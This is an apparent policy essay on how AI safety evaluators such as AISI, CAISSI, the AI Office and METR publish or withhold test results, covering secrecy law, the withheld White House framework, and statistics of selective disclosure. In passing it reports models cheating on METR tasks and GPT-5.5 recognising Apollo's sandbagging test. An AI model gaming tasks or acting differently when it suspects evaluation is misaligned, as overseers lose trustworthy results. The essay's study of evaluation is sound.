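A judge can reject an agency's use of any exemption and order the record released, but rarely overrules an agency that carefully justifies withholding it on security grounds. In *Accuracy in Media, Inc. v. Department of Defense* (2024), the federal district court in Washington, D.C., said it gives "substantial weight" to a detailed statement from the agency. To overcome that statement, the person requesting the records needs contrary evidence or signs of bad faith.

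The act doesn't apply to METR or OpenAI, so it covers their documents only when an agency holds copies. Britain's freedom of information law applies to AISI because AISI is part of a government department. It too has exemptions for commercial interests and national security, and the Information Commissioner can order a department to release information it has wrongly withheld.

### Article 78 of the EU's AI Act

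Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, and not to undermine investigations or national security. These duties would also apply to any outside experts the AI Office hired to test a model.

The article allows some publication. It lets the authorities still exchange information and issue warnings, and it refers to the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, one of which protects people who expose wrongdoing in the public interest. A developer can agree to the release of its own secrets. Otherwise the Commission has to decide how much of a finding it can publish without revealing them, and the EU courts can overrule it.

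Members of the public can also request Commission documents under the EU's general access rules. The Commission may refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Nobody yet knows how it would apply these rules to a frontier model, because by 6 December it had not announced any evaluation under Article 92.

### Details that evaluators withhold themselves

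An evaluator may withhold details it is free to publish, such as the exact prompt that got past a model's safeguards. It needs no one's permission to release them later, and can often do so once the developer has fixed the flaw. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous remain unsafe to publish even after the developer updates the model.

Evaluators can also withhold the names of the models. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, a May 2024 update from the UK AISI, gave test results for models code-named Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Readers could see how much the models differed but couldn't tell which company needed to improve its safeguards. AISI has since named models regularly.

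### Full reports and a few sentences in a system card

The American and British institutes published much fuller results in late 2024. They had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and they wrote a technical report on each. A timeline in EA Crux Project's *US AISI* lists the Sonnet test as the institutes' first joint evaluation. The Sonnet report came out in November, four weeks after the model, and the o1 report followed in December, 13 days after OpenAI launched the full model.

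Both reports covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet report also covered safeguards. They described the tests and compared each model with others. For example, o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The challenges were public, so other researchers could try them. The reports came too late to help anyone decide on launch day whether to use the models, but they let outsiders see what two governments had tested and how.

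A system card usually gives much less detail about a government test. The developer writes the card and decides what to include, and an outside tester's findings may take up a few sentences in a document of a hundred pages or more. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Such entries show that AISI found problems, but to judge how serious they were, a reader would also need to know what the testers tried, how long it took and whether the fixes worked.

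UK AISI gives those details more often when it publishes under its own name. Its Zero Energy report gave the number of runs, their cost and the setup error that had made the task easier. The institute also sometimes publishes before a model's general release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* appeared in April, when Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations. So a government evaluator can publish a report on a dangerous model before the public can use it, as long as neither the developer nor the evaluator's own government blocks publication.

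### The halt to CAISI's reports

The American centre, then called CAISI, was still publishing in spring 2026, and released its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on 1 May. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. The Journal connected the pause to fears that people could use models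 such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. It also reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The government hasn't published the instruction, so its exact scope is unknown, but CAISI's record since June suggests that it didn't cover everything. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They wrote it before Moonshot's planned release date for the downloadable weights. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 produced none. AISI nevertheless concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone told it to and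 gave it initial access.

This was a detailed public report on hacking, the subject that most worried the White House, and it included results for American models. But it assessed a Chinese model that anyone would soon be able to download. A report that exposes a foreign competitor's weaknesses also suits the administration better than one about an American developer's next product.

Members of Congress objected to the halt for different reasons. Budd wrote on 26 June, before the August questions that ABC News mentions. He accepted that the NSA should help protect critical infrastructure and that adversaries might steal American technology. But he argued that CAISI helps researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models through its reports, and he asked the White House to let it publish "to the extent possible".

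In a letter dated 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary to justify the halt by 1 September (Khanna, 2026). He was especially concerned about propaganda. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's views and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate", but according to press reports he cites, the centre had stopped including such findings in its reports. The July report on Kimi K3 covered only hacking, so it doesn't address this complaint.

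### What CAISSI still publishes

The Associated Press's report on 8 November that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. A page of recent announcements from NIST, its parent institute, includes an item about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the company Scale published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

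On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from an AI model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, and anyone can comment until 22 February 2027.

CAISSI therefore still publishes methods and some work on Chinese models. Unlike the 2024 reports, none of these publications gives the centre's findings from testing an American developer's unreleased model. The centre probably stopped publishing such findings before June. The two earlier CAISI evaluations that Budd cites are both about DeepSeek, although the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

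### The lawsuit over the framework

The White House also kept its testing rules secret. On 3 August it announced that the voluntary framework was finished. Many observers had expected to read it, because Executive Order 14409 classifies only the hacking benchmark and its threshold. An official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

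In a letter of the same date (U.S. Senate, 2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration how it decides to restrict a model, which laws it relies on and whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework and related records from four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group says it wants the rules, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified benchmarks or threshold. It argues that companies left out of the scheme can't find out why, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. It also argues that delay defeats the purpose of the request, because developers release new models every few weeks and officials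 may apply the secret rules to each one.

The group asked for a quick ruling. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of the month. Gold (2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had also written to the White House seeking the release of its AI framework. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

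The government then sent Protect Democracy 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that the pages revealed very little. On 15 September, in a joint report to the court, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework's text and documents naming the trusted partners. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats in Congress were still asking for the framework in early October.

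The refusal came on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported it in early November and noted that it came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter and the index that came with it. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

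| Record | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The messages on this list, dated from 25 June to 17 September, identify partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government said it had drawn these partners from confidential customer lists. So the trusted-partner stage was in use by late summer, and developers' existing customers seem to have been the main candidates.

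The government's reasons for withholding the framework are open to challenge. Exemption 1 applies only to classified information, but in August an official treated the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later. The 2009 order allows this even after someone has requested a document, as long as a senior official takes part personally. Or the official may have been speaking loosely about a document with some classified passages. In that case the government would normally have to release the rest, but it states in its letter that it can't reasonably separate any part of it.

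For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. A seven-page set of rules that the government wrote itself seems unlikely to qualify. The court might also have to rule on Exemption 3 separately from Exemption 1, because the two claims rest on different grounds. In an intelligence case summarised in the Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), the court could treat the two exemptions as one question because both claims concerned intelligence sources and methods.

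Exemption 5 protects advice that officials give before a decision. In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency generally can't use this exemption to hide the rules it actually applies. The government could reply that a voluntary framework isn't a set of binding rules. The government needs only one valid exemption for each passage, so Protect Democracy has to defeat all three to get the whole text. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions when it published its report on 6 November.

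### How much could be published safely

The security case for secrecy is strongest for working attacks, which criminals could copy, and for test questions, which developers could train on. Results can be sensitive even without such details. If the NSA announced that an unreleased model was far better at hacking than any other, foreign spies would know which weights to steal. A list of trusted partners that had the model could also help them, because some of those companies might be easier to break into than the developer.

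Secrecy about the threshold is harder to assess. A developer that knew the exact threshold might adjust a model to score just below it. But the threshold is a score on a secret test, so the number alone would be of little use to an attacker. The government could publish a general description, such as "able to take over a defended company network without human help", and keep the exact score classified. Companies could then estimate whether their models were likely to qualify. The EU and California publish their thresholds for computing power, but those are less sensitive because they don't depend on secret tests.

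Methods and summaries are usually easier to release than the tasks themselves. In its July report on open-weight models, the AI Security Institute said it uses short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and longer attacks on simulated networks. It named the models and gave their results, so readers could understand what it had measured without seeing a task they could copy. CAISI's draft guide on uplift shows that the American government also considers some of its methods safe to discuss in public.

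Protect Democracy cites the response to the Hugging Face attack as a precedent. About six weeks after the attack, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on what had happened, why its safeguards had failed and what it would change. METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions. If the company and two outside organisations could explain a real attack in such detail, the government should be able to publish a summary of a simulated one. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI could fix its own systems before publishing, whereas an agency may find a weakness in software that thousands of organisations still use. That justifies delaying some details until those organisations have had time to install a fix.

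The case for secrecy is weakest for the framework. Describing who reviews a model, how long they have it and how a company can object wouldn't help anyone hack into a network. If a few sentences are sensitive, officials could redact them or put them in a classified annex, as the senators suggested for their own questions. The White House has already explained the rules to the companies it invited, but smaller developers, allied governments and most of the researchers who might notice a mistake in the rules still don't know them.

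## What an outsider can conclude from an unpublished result

When the details of a test stay secret, the public may learn only that an outside body tested the model. The evaluator could have spent a month with a version that had no safeguards, or an afternoon with an ordinary account. To interpret the test, a reader needs to know at least which version the evaluator tested, what access it had, how many trials it ran, and what result would have counted as a failure.

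OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples of how much a result can change with the test conditions. When AISI raised the token limit on one simulated network from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59%. It was still improving at the higher limit, so even that score was a lower bound. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers checked the runs and removed successes the model had achieved by cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

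Knowing the pass mark matters just as much. The NSA's threshold for hacking ability is classified, so even after an announcement that a model fell below it, a hospital wouldn't know what the model could do to its network.

### Reporting standards

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts before writing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, one of several lists of what an evaluation report should contain. Under this checklist, a report on tests of chemical and biological abilities should give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of questions and runs, and the uncertainty in the score. It should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, whether the testers had registered in advance what would prove their conclusions wrong, and how much time there was to interpret the results before deployment. The last item helps readers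 judge whether anyone could have acted on the results.

OpenAI's list is similar but puts more weight on checking whether a score is valid. It cites Apollo's test of whether GPT-5.5 would underperform if good scores might lead to retraining or a blocked release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test, so a reader who saw only the score would have been too confident in the result.

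McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave details that could help an attacker out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) also says evaluators may withhold such details, but should still disclose their methods, the configuration they tested and the limits of their results.

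The first international guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is narrower. It comes from NAAIMES, a network of government institutes in nine countries and the EU, and tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to document how they run the test. It does not cover interpreting results, attacks on safeguards, or tests of how a model tends to behave, which together make up much of the work before a release.

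Public results often fall short of these standards too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, so publishing a score is not enough to let others check it.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose an evaluator discloses that it attacked a model's safeguards 30 times and they never failed. If each attack has the same probability *p* of succeeding, and the attacks are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

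(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Thirty trials with no successes give an upper bound of about 10%, and 3,000 give one of about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a million attempts would still produce about 1,000 successes, and a popular model may face far more than a million attempts.

Drug regulators use the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. Subgroups matter in AI testing because attackers will use whichever method works. If an evaluator spreads 3,000 trials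 evenly over 100 methods of attack, it has tried each method only 30 times, and the bound for any single method is 10%.

The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand small rewordings of the same prompt may provide little more evidence than one trial. The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, so it doesn't cover methods nobody tried.

The same arithmetic works when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which gives a 95% lower bound of about 78% for its success rate under those conditions. Readers can calculate this only because AISI published the number of runs.

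### What silence can show

An evaluator's choice of which results to publish can itself be informative. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a severe problem. A test flags 80% of those 200 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 800. The evaluator withholds all the bad results and publishes half of the good ones.

Of the 200 models with a severe problem, the test flags 160 and misses 40. Of the other 800, it wrongly flags 80 and clears 720. Publishing half of the good results then divides the models like this:

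| Result | Severe problem | No severe problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, withheld | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Good, withheld | 20 | 360 | 380 |
| Good, published | 20 | 360 | 380 |
| All models | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The public sees no result for 620 models (240 + 380), of which 180 (160 + 20) have a severe problem. For an outsider, the lack of a published result therefore raises the chance of a severe problem from 20% to about 29% (180/620). A published good result lowers it to about 5% (20/380).

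Now suppose the evaluator withholds half of the good results and half of the bad ones. The public hears nothing about 500 models. Of these, 120 had bad results, and 80 of those have a severe problem. The other 380 had good results, and 20 of those have one. In total, 100 of the 500 have a severe problem, so an unpublished result leaves the outsider's estimate at 20%, where it started. After a published good result, the chance of a severe problem is still about 5%, because the test is as accurate as before.

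The more routinely an evaluator publishes good results, the more strongly silence suggests a problem. If the evaluator published 90% of the good results and none of the bad ones, 52% of the models with unpublished results would have a severe problem. But an outsider often doesn't know whether a model was tested. If the evaluator in the original example tested only half of all models, chosen at random, silence would raise the chance of a severe problem only to about 23%.

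Real evaluators don't publish these rates, so nobody can do this calculation for an actual model. But an evaluator's publication rule still affects how to interpret a missing report. CAISI no longer publishes its findings on American developers' unreleased models, so outsiders can conclude almost nothing about one of those models from the lack of a report. AISI publishes often, so a missing report might be a mild warning, but it might also mean that AISI had no access or was busy with other work.

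### A fixed public summary

An evaluator can avoid this guesswork by publishing a short result in the same form after every test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does something close to this with mock attacks on nuclear sites. Every three years, a team tries to get past each site's guards and simulate either stealing nuclear material or destroying enough equipment to release radiation. The NRC grades each exercise as effective, marginal, ineffective or indeterminate, and publishes definitions of the grades.

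The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* rates the guards' performance in 2025 as effective in 30 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two. The NRC cancelled three more exercises, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in government funding. Details of the failures are in a non-public annex. Because the NRC accounts for every exercise, including the cancelled ones, a reader can see that it hasn't left out the bad results.

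The public still has to trust the grading. Every ineffective exercise since 2018 led to a "Green" finding, the category for problems of very low significance. That rating seems low for failing to stop a mock attack on a nuclear site. There may be good reasons for it, but they aren't public. The totals could also mean something different after 2028, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission plans to watch one exercise run by each site instead of running its own.

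Britain used a summary in words to report on equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Specialists at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre examined the company's products, and an oversight board reported on the risk to national security. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* concluded that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated". In its 2018 annual report, the board said it could "only provide limited assurance" about the long term. Readers could tell that the board had become less confident without seeing instructions for exploiting a flaw.

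A similar form for AI models could give the version, the testers' access, the number of trials and a grade. Anonymous totals like the NRC's would be less useful, since customers need to know which model did badly. The most sensitive grades might still have to wait until after release, so that they don't guide thieves.

### Committing to a result in advance

An evaluator can also prove later that nobody has rewritten a secret report. It publishes the report's hash on the day it finishes the report. When it releases the report, anyone can compute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

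Anthropic (2026) uses this method for security flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. On 2 November its public ledger held 7,349 hashes. At first, an entry shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity once it has told the software's maintainers, and the project's name when the disclosure period ends. If it withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list with a note.

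For AI tests, the evaluator could also commit to the pass mark before seeing any scores. The NSA could publish a hash of its classified threshold now and reveal the threshold years later, which would show whether officials had moved it to suit a particular company. If the threshold is short, the agency would need to add random characters before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could hash every possible threshold until one matched.

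A hash doesn't show that a report is true or force the evaluator to release it. A dishonest evaluator could commit to two contradictory reports and later reveal the more convenient one, so the public list should have exactly one entry for each test. Someone independent should also record the dates. Anthropic takes its commitment dates from its own records, and some are earlier than the day the hash appeared.

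### A second evaluator or a cleared reader

A second test can catch what the first one missed. In the invented example, 20 of the 380 models with a published good result had a severe problem. If another evaluator ran an equally accurate but independent test on all 380, 4 of those 20 and 324 of the other 360 would pass. About 1% of the models that passed both tests would have a severe problem (4/328), down from 5%. If both evaluators used the same questions and missed the same problems, the second result would add almost no information.

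Such checks are rare even for public tests. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Some of these gaps probably reflect different settings rather than mistakes, but an outsider cannot tell from a single secret score whether another tester might have got a different one.

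A second body can also examine the evaluator. Ernst & Young audited whether HCSEC could work independently of Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The audit gave outsiders some reason to trust HCSEC's findings, though it didn't test whether they were right.

Another option is to let a few people with security clearance read everything. American law requires the NRC to send one Senate and one House committee classified and unclassified reports on its mock attacks, including what each site did to correct its problems. For 2024 the NRC told Congress that it had no classified items to report. Congress could demand the same reports for AI tests. Legislators could then compare the public summary with the evidence behind it, and ask why a model went on sale after a bad result. But they couldn't tell voters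 what they had read, and without cleared expert staff, few of them could judge whether 30 trials were enough. Cleared inspectors would have the expertise, but the public would again have to trust their conclusions without seeing the evidence.

### Delayed release

An evaluator could also promise to publish a full report on a fixed date, once the developer has had time to repair the model.

The publication date has to be set before anyone knows the result. If publication has to wait for a repair, the delay may be very long. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, about one in eight. If the developer can ask for extra time after seeing the findings, the worst reports will tend to come out last, which brings back the problem of selective silence.

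A delayed report on an AI model may appear after the developer has replaced the model. The report would come too late for most customers, but it would still let them check whether the evaluator's original summary was fair and the developer's public claims were honest. This could help them decide how far to trust the next summary.

### When the developer fixes the fault

An unpublished finding can still make users safer, for example when a tester finds a prompt that gets past a filter and the developer repairs the filter before launch. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* reports that work with the American and British institutes "led to concrete improvements in our systems".

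But this defence of secrecy depends on the developer acting on what it learns. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. An outsider who hears only that a developer received the findings can't tell whether it acted on them.

The best evidence of a repair would be a retest by the same evaluator on the version that customers will get. The evaluator should repeat the original attack and try new ones the developer hasn't seen, in case the developer has blocked one prompt and left the weakness in place. The retest also needs enough attempts. If an attack used to work one time in ten and the repair did nothing, ten new attempts would all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while 30 would all fail only about 4% of the time.

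The evaluator could publish the severity of the fault, the dates of both tests, and the number of attempts and successes in each without revealing the attack. If it found a dangerous ability rather than a weakness in a filter, a statement that the fault was "fixed" would need more explanation, because the developer might have removed the ability or only trained the model to refuse requests for it.

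Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* reports that in 2020 the Huawei board found limited progress on problems from the year before and left its level of assurance unchanged. The board wanted "sustained evidence" of better engineering as well as individual repairs, according to Converge Digest, and HCSEC and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre would have to verify that evidence. An AI evaluator could collect such evidence by recording how many hours its testers need to find the first serious flaw in each new model. If the developer's methods were improving, that time should increase from one model to the next, provided the testers were equally skilled and had the same access.

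## Independence from developers and from politicians

A published grade or a successful retest is only as trustworthy as the evaluator behind it. An evaluator can be independent in some ways but not others. METR takes no money from developers but needs their permission to test an unreleased model. The AI Office can demand access to a model, but it is part of the European Commission, which politicians run.

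### Six questions to ask about an evaluator

- Who appoints and dismisses the head? A director who could lose the job overnight has a reason to avoid results that annoy whoever makes that decision.
- Who funds the work? An evaluator with one main source of money can't easily afford to offend it.
- Who sets the standard? Whoever writes the test and the pass mark can influence which models pass.
- Who chooses the models? An evaluator that tests only what developers offer may never see the most worrying ones.
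- Who can suppress a result? Honest testing doesn't help the public if someone else can keep the findings in a drawer.
- Where do staff go next? A tester who hopes to work for a developer, usually for much higher pay, may hesitate to embarrass it.

Laws, budgets, contracts and job histories answer most of these questions, so an outsider can check them without having to judge anyone's character. In early December 2026, the answers for three government evaluators and METR were roughly these:

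| | CAISSI | AISI | AI Office | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Commerce Department, reportedly with White House involvement | British government | European Commission | Its own board |
| Money | US federal budget | British taxpayers | EU budget | Mainly donors, plus free tokens from developers |
| Standard | CAISSI, on subjects set partly by the White House | AISI | The AI Act and the Commission | METR |
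| Choice of unreleased models | Developers, by agreement | Developers, by agreement | Unclear before a model reaches the EU market | Developers, by agreement |
| Power to suppress | The administration, and developers through confidentiality terms | Ministers, and developers through confidentiality terms | The Commission, subject to the EU courts | Developers, as far as the contract allows |
| Limits on staff who leave | Can't represent a new employer to the government on some matters | Senior staff need clearance for outside jobs, for up to two years | Must report new jobs for two years | Very few |

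The table shows who holds each power, not whether anyone has abused it. CAISSI is the only one of the four whose government has reportedly ordered it to stop publishing.

AISI's independence is vulnerable because its parent department also wants the developers' business. A minister might receive a bad result about an Anthropic model while hoping for the company's help with public services. AISI has nevertheless published many unflattering findings about its partners' models. The earlier plan to turn it into an arm's-length body would have made it harder for a future minister to stop such publication.

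The AI Office is the least dependent on developers, because it enforces a legal standard and can fine a company that refuses access. It is less protected from politics. The Commission, which decides on fines, also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the big developers are based. It also selects the members of the scientific panel and can ignore their alerts.

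No politician can dismiss METR's head. But METR receives money from AISI and the AI Office, so it isn't a disinterested judge of either. It also belongs to a small field in which people move between developers, evaluators and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which METR later split off, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the American institute. METR could do little to stop its staff from joining a developer, because California, where it is based, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements.

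Governments also recruit from the industry. Two of AISI's early senior hires were Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Banning such hires would make an evaluator look more independent but would probably make it worse at testing, since few people outside the industry have worked on frontier models. The usual remedies are to make them sell their shares and keep them out of decisions about a former employer. Ian Hogarth, the investor who led the British taskforce that became AISI, agreed in 2023 to sell his personal holdings in companies building frontier models.

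### CAISSI's directors

The American centre has had the most trouble with independence from developers. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. He was gone within days, and accounts differ on why.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose someone else while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Washington Post, as summarised by MeriTalk, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. ABC News describes him as hired and then fired. The accounts agree on the outcome but differ on whether the department dismissed a director or replaced one who hadn't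 quite started.

A director who had just left Anthropic would have had an obvious conflict of interest when testing its models, though officials could have assigned those tests to a deputy. But Anthropic was also in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". If the Post is right, the White House may have been protecting the centre from a developer's influence or punishing a developer it disliked, and the public record doesn't show which.

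Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, after three months, and the department gave no reason (Quartz, 2026). A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but the April announcement, which Mitchell quotes, called Fall the centre's next director and mentioned no time limit. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting head. He had joined NIST three weeks earlier from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering (NIST, 2026).

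In July the department expected to name a new director within weeks, but ABC News reported on 8 November that there still wasn't one. An acting head with another full-time job has less time to defend the centre, and one whom officials can replace at any time will find it hard to resist them.

### The informal line to the White House

The Associated Press story on ABC News also reports that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cites two former government officials who knew about the conversations and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The story doesn't name the office, describe what staff have to report, or include a document. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to the new Super Intelligence Force, but nobody has reported that this is the office in question.

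NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September, gives a different official reporting line, describing the centre as a research unit "reporting directly to the NIST Director". Both accounts can be true, since an informal arrangement wouldn't appear on an organisation chart. The Associated Press calls the centre an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, which is harder to defend. The centre is part of an institute whose director answers to a cabinet secretary, and no law protects the centre's head from dismissal.

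Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that someone could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. With a budget of $10 million a year, the centre would benefit from a powerful supporter, and even excellent reports can change nothing if nobody in power listens to the office that writes them.

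AISI's experience partly supports the second view. Its directors brief the prime minister, and the Treasury has promised it more money. But AISI also publishes, so the public can compare ministers' actions with at least some of the testers' findings. There was no sign yet of a similar reward in Washington. On 30 September, none of the six teams on the careers page was hiring.

The new reporting line may also matter less than press coverage suggests. Administration officials reportedly halted the centre's public reports in June, months before the Associated Press described the informal arrangement, so the White House evidently didn't need that reporting line to influence the centre. Restoring the centre's independence would require a rule about who may stop a report and on what grounds, rather than a return to the old organisation chart.

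Politicians also influence what the centre studies. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) asked for the tests of Chinese models for Communist Party views, and told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. An elected government is entitled to set priorities for a public laboratory, but some subjects may then never be studied. In an essay on hidden loyalties in government AI, the Foundation for American Innovation argues that the executive branch has every incentive to find a model that secretly favours its developer, but none to look for one that secretly favours the executive branch. Even an honest evaluator under the president's control might therefore never test for loyalty to the executive branch.

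### The NSA's double role

Tests of models' hacking ability under Executive Order 14409 raise the third question, who sets the standard. The NSA's director sets the threshold and, as the order is usually read, also applies it. Mingyan Liu objects, in a piece for the Federation of American Scientists, that this leaves no outsider with the expertise and authority to catch a mistake. If the benchmark included a broken task that no model could solve, every model would look slightly safer than it was, and only the people who wrote the benchmark could notice.

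The White House order requires the director to consult other officials, including the head of CISA. The consultation requirement doesn't give them a veto, and CISA is poorly placed to challenge the director. According to the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. NIST's advice on designing the process is also less direct than the White House first planned. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, points out that the May draft had officials consult the NIST director, while the signed version has them consult the commerce secretary through the NIST director.

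Many regulators both set a standard and apply it. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, decides what evidence a new drug needs and whether the drug has it. Companies and patients can accept this because the agency publishes its criteria and a court can review its decisions. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) makes this comparison and finds that the NSA's process lacks these safeguards. The NSA's combination of roles is a problem mainly because its process is secret. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies on Congress's behalf.

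The NSA also has interests of its own. It is an intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks, and according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites, it was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. A low threshold would give the NSA more models to examine and possibly to use. The NSA is also part of Hegseth's department, so a department in open conflict with Anthropic helps decide how the government classifies Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that either interest has affected a decision, but none would be expected while the threshold is secret.

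### Research centres as assessors

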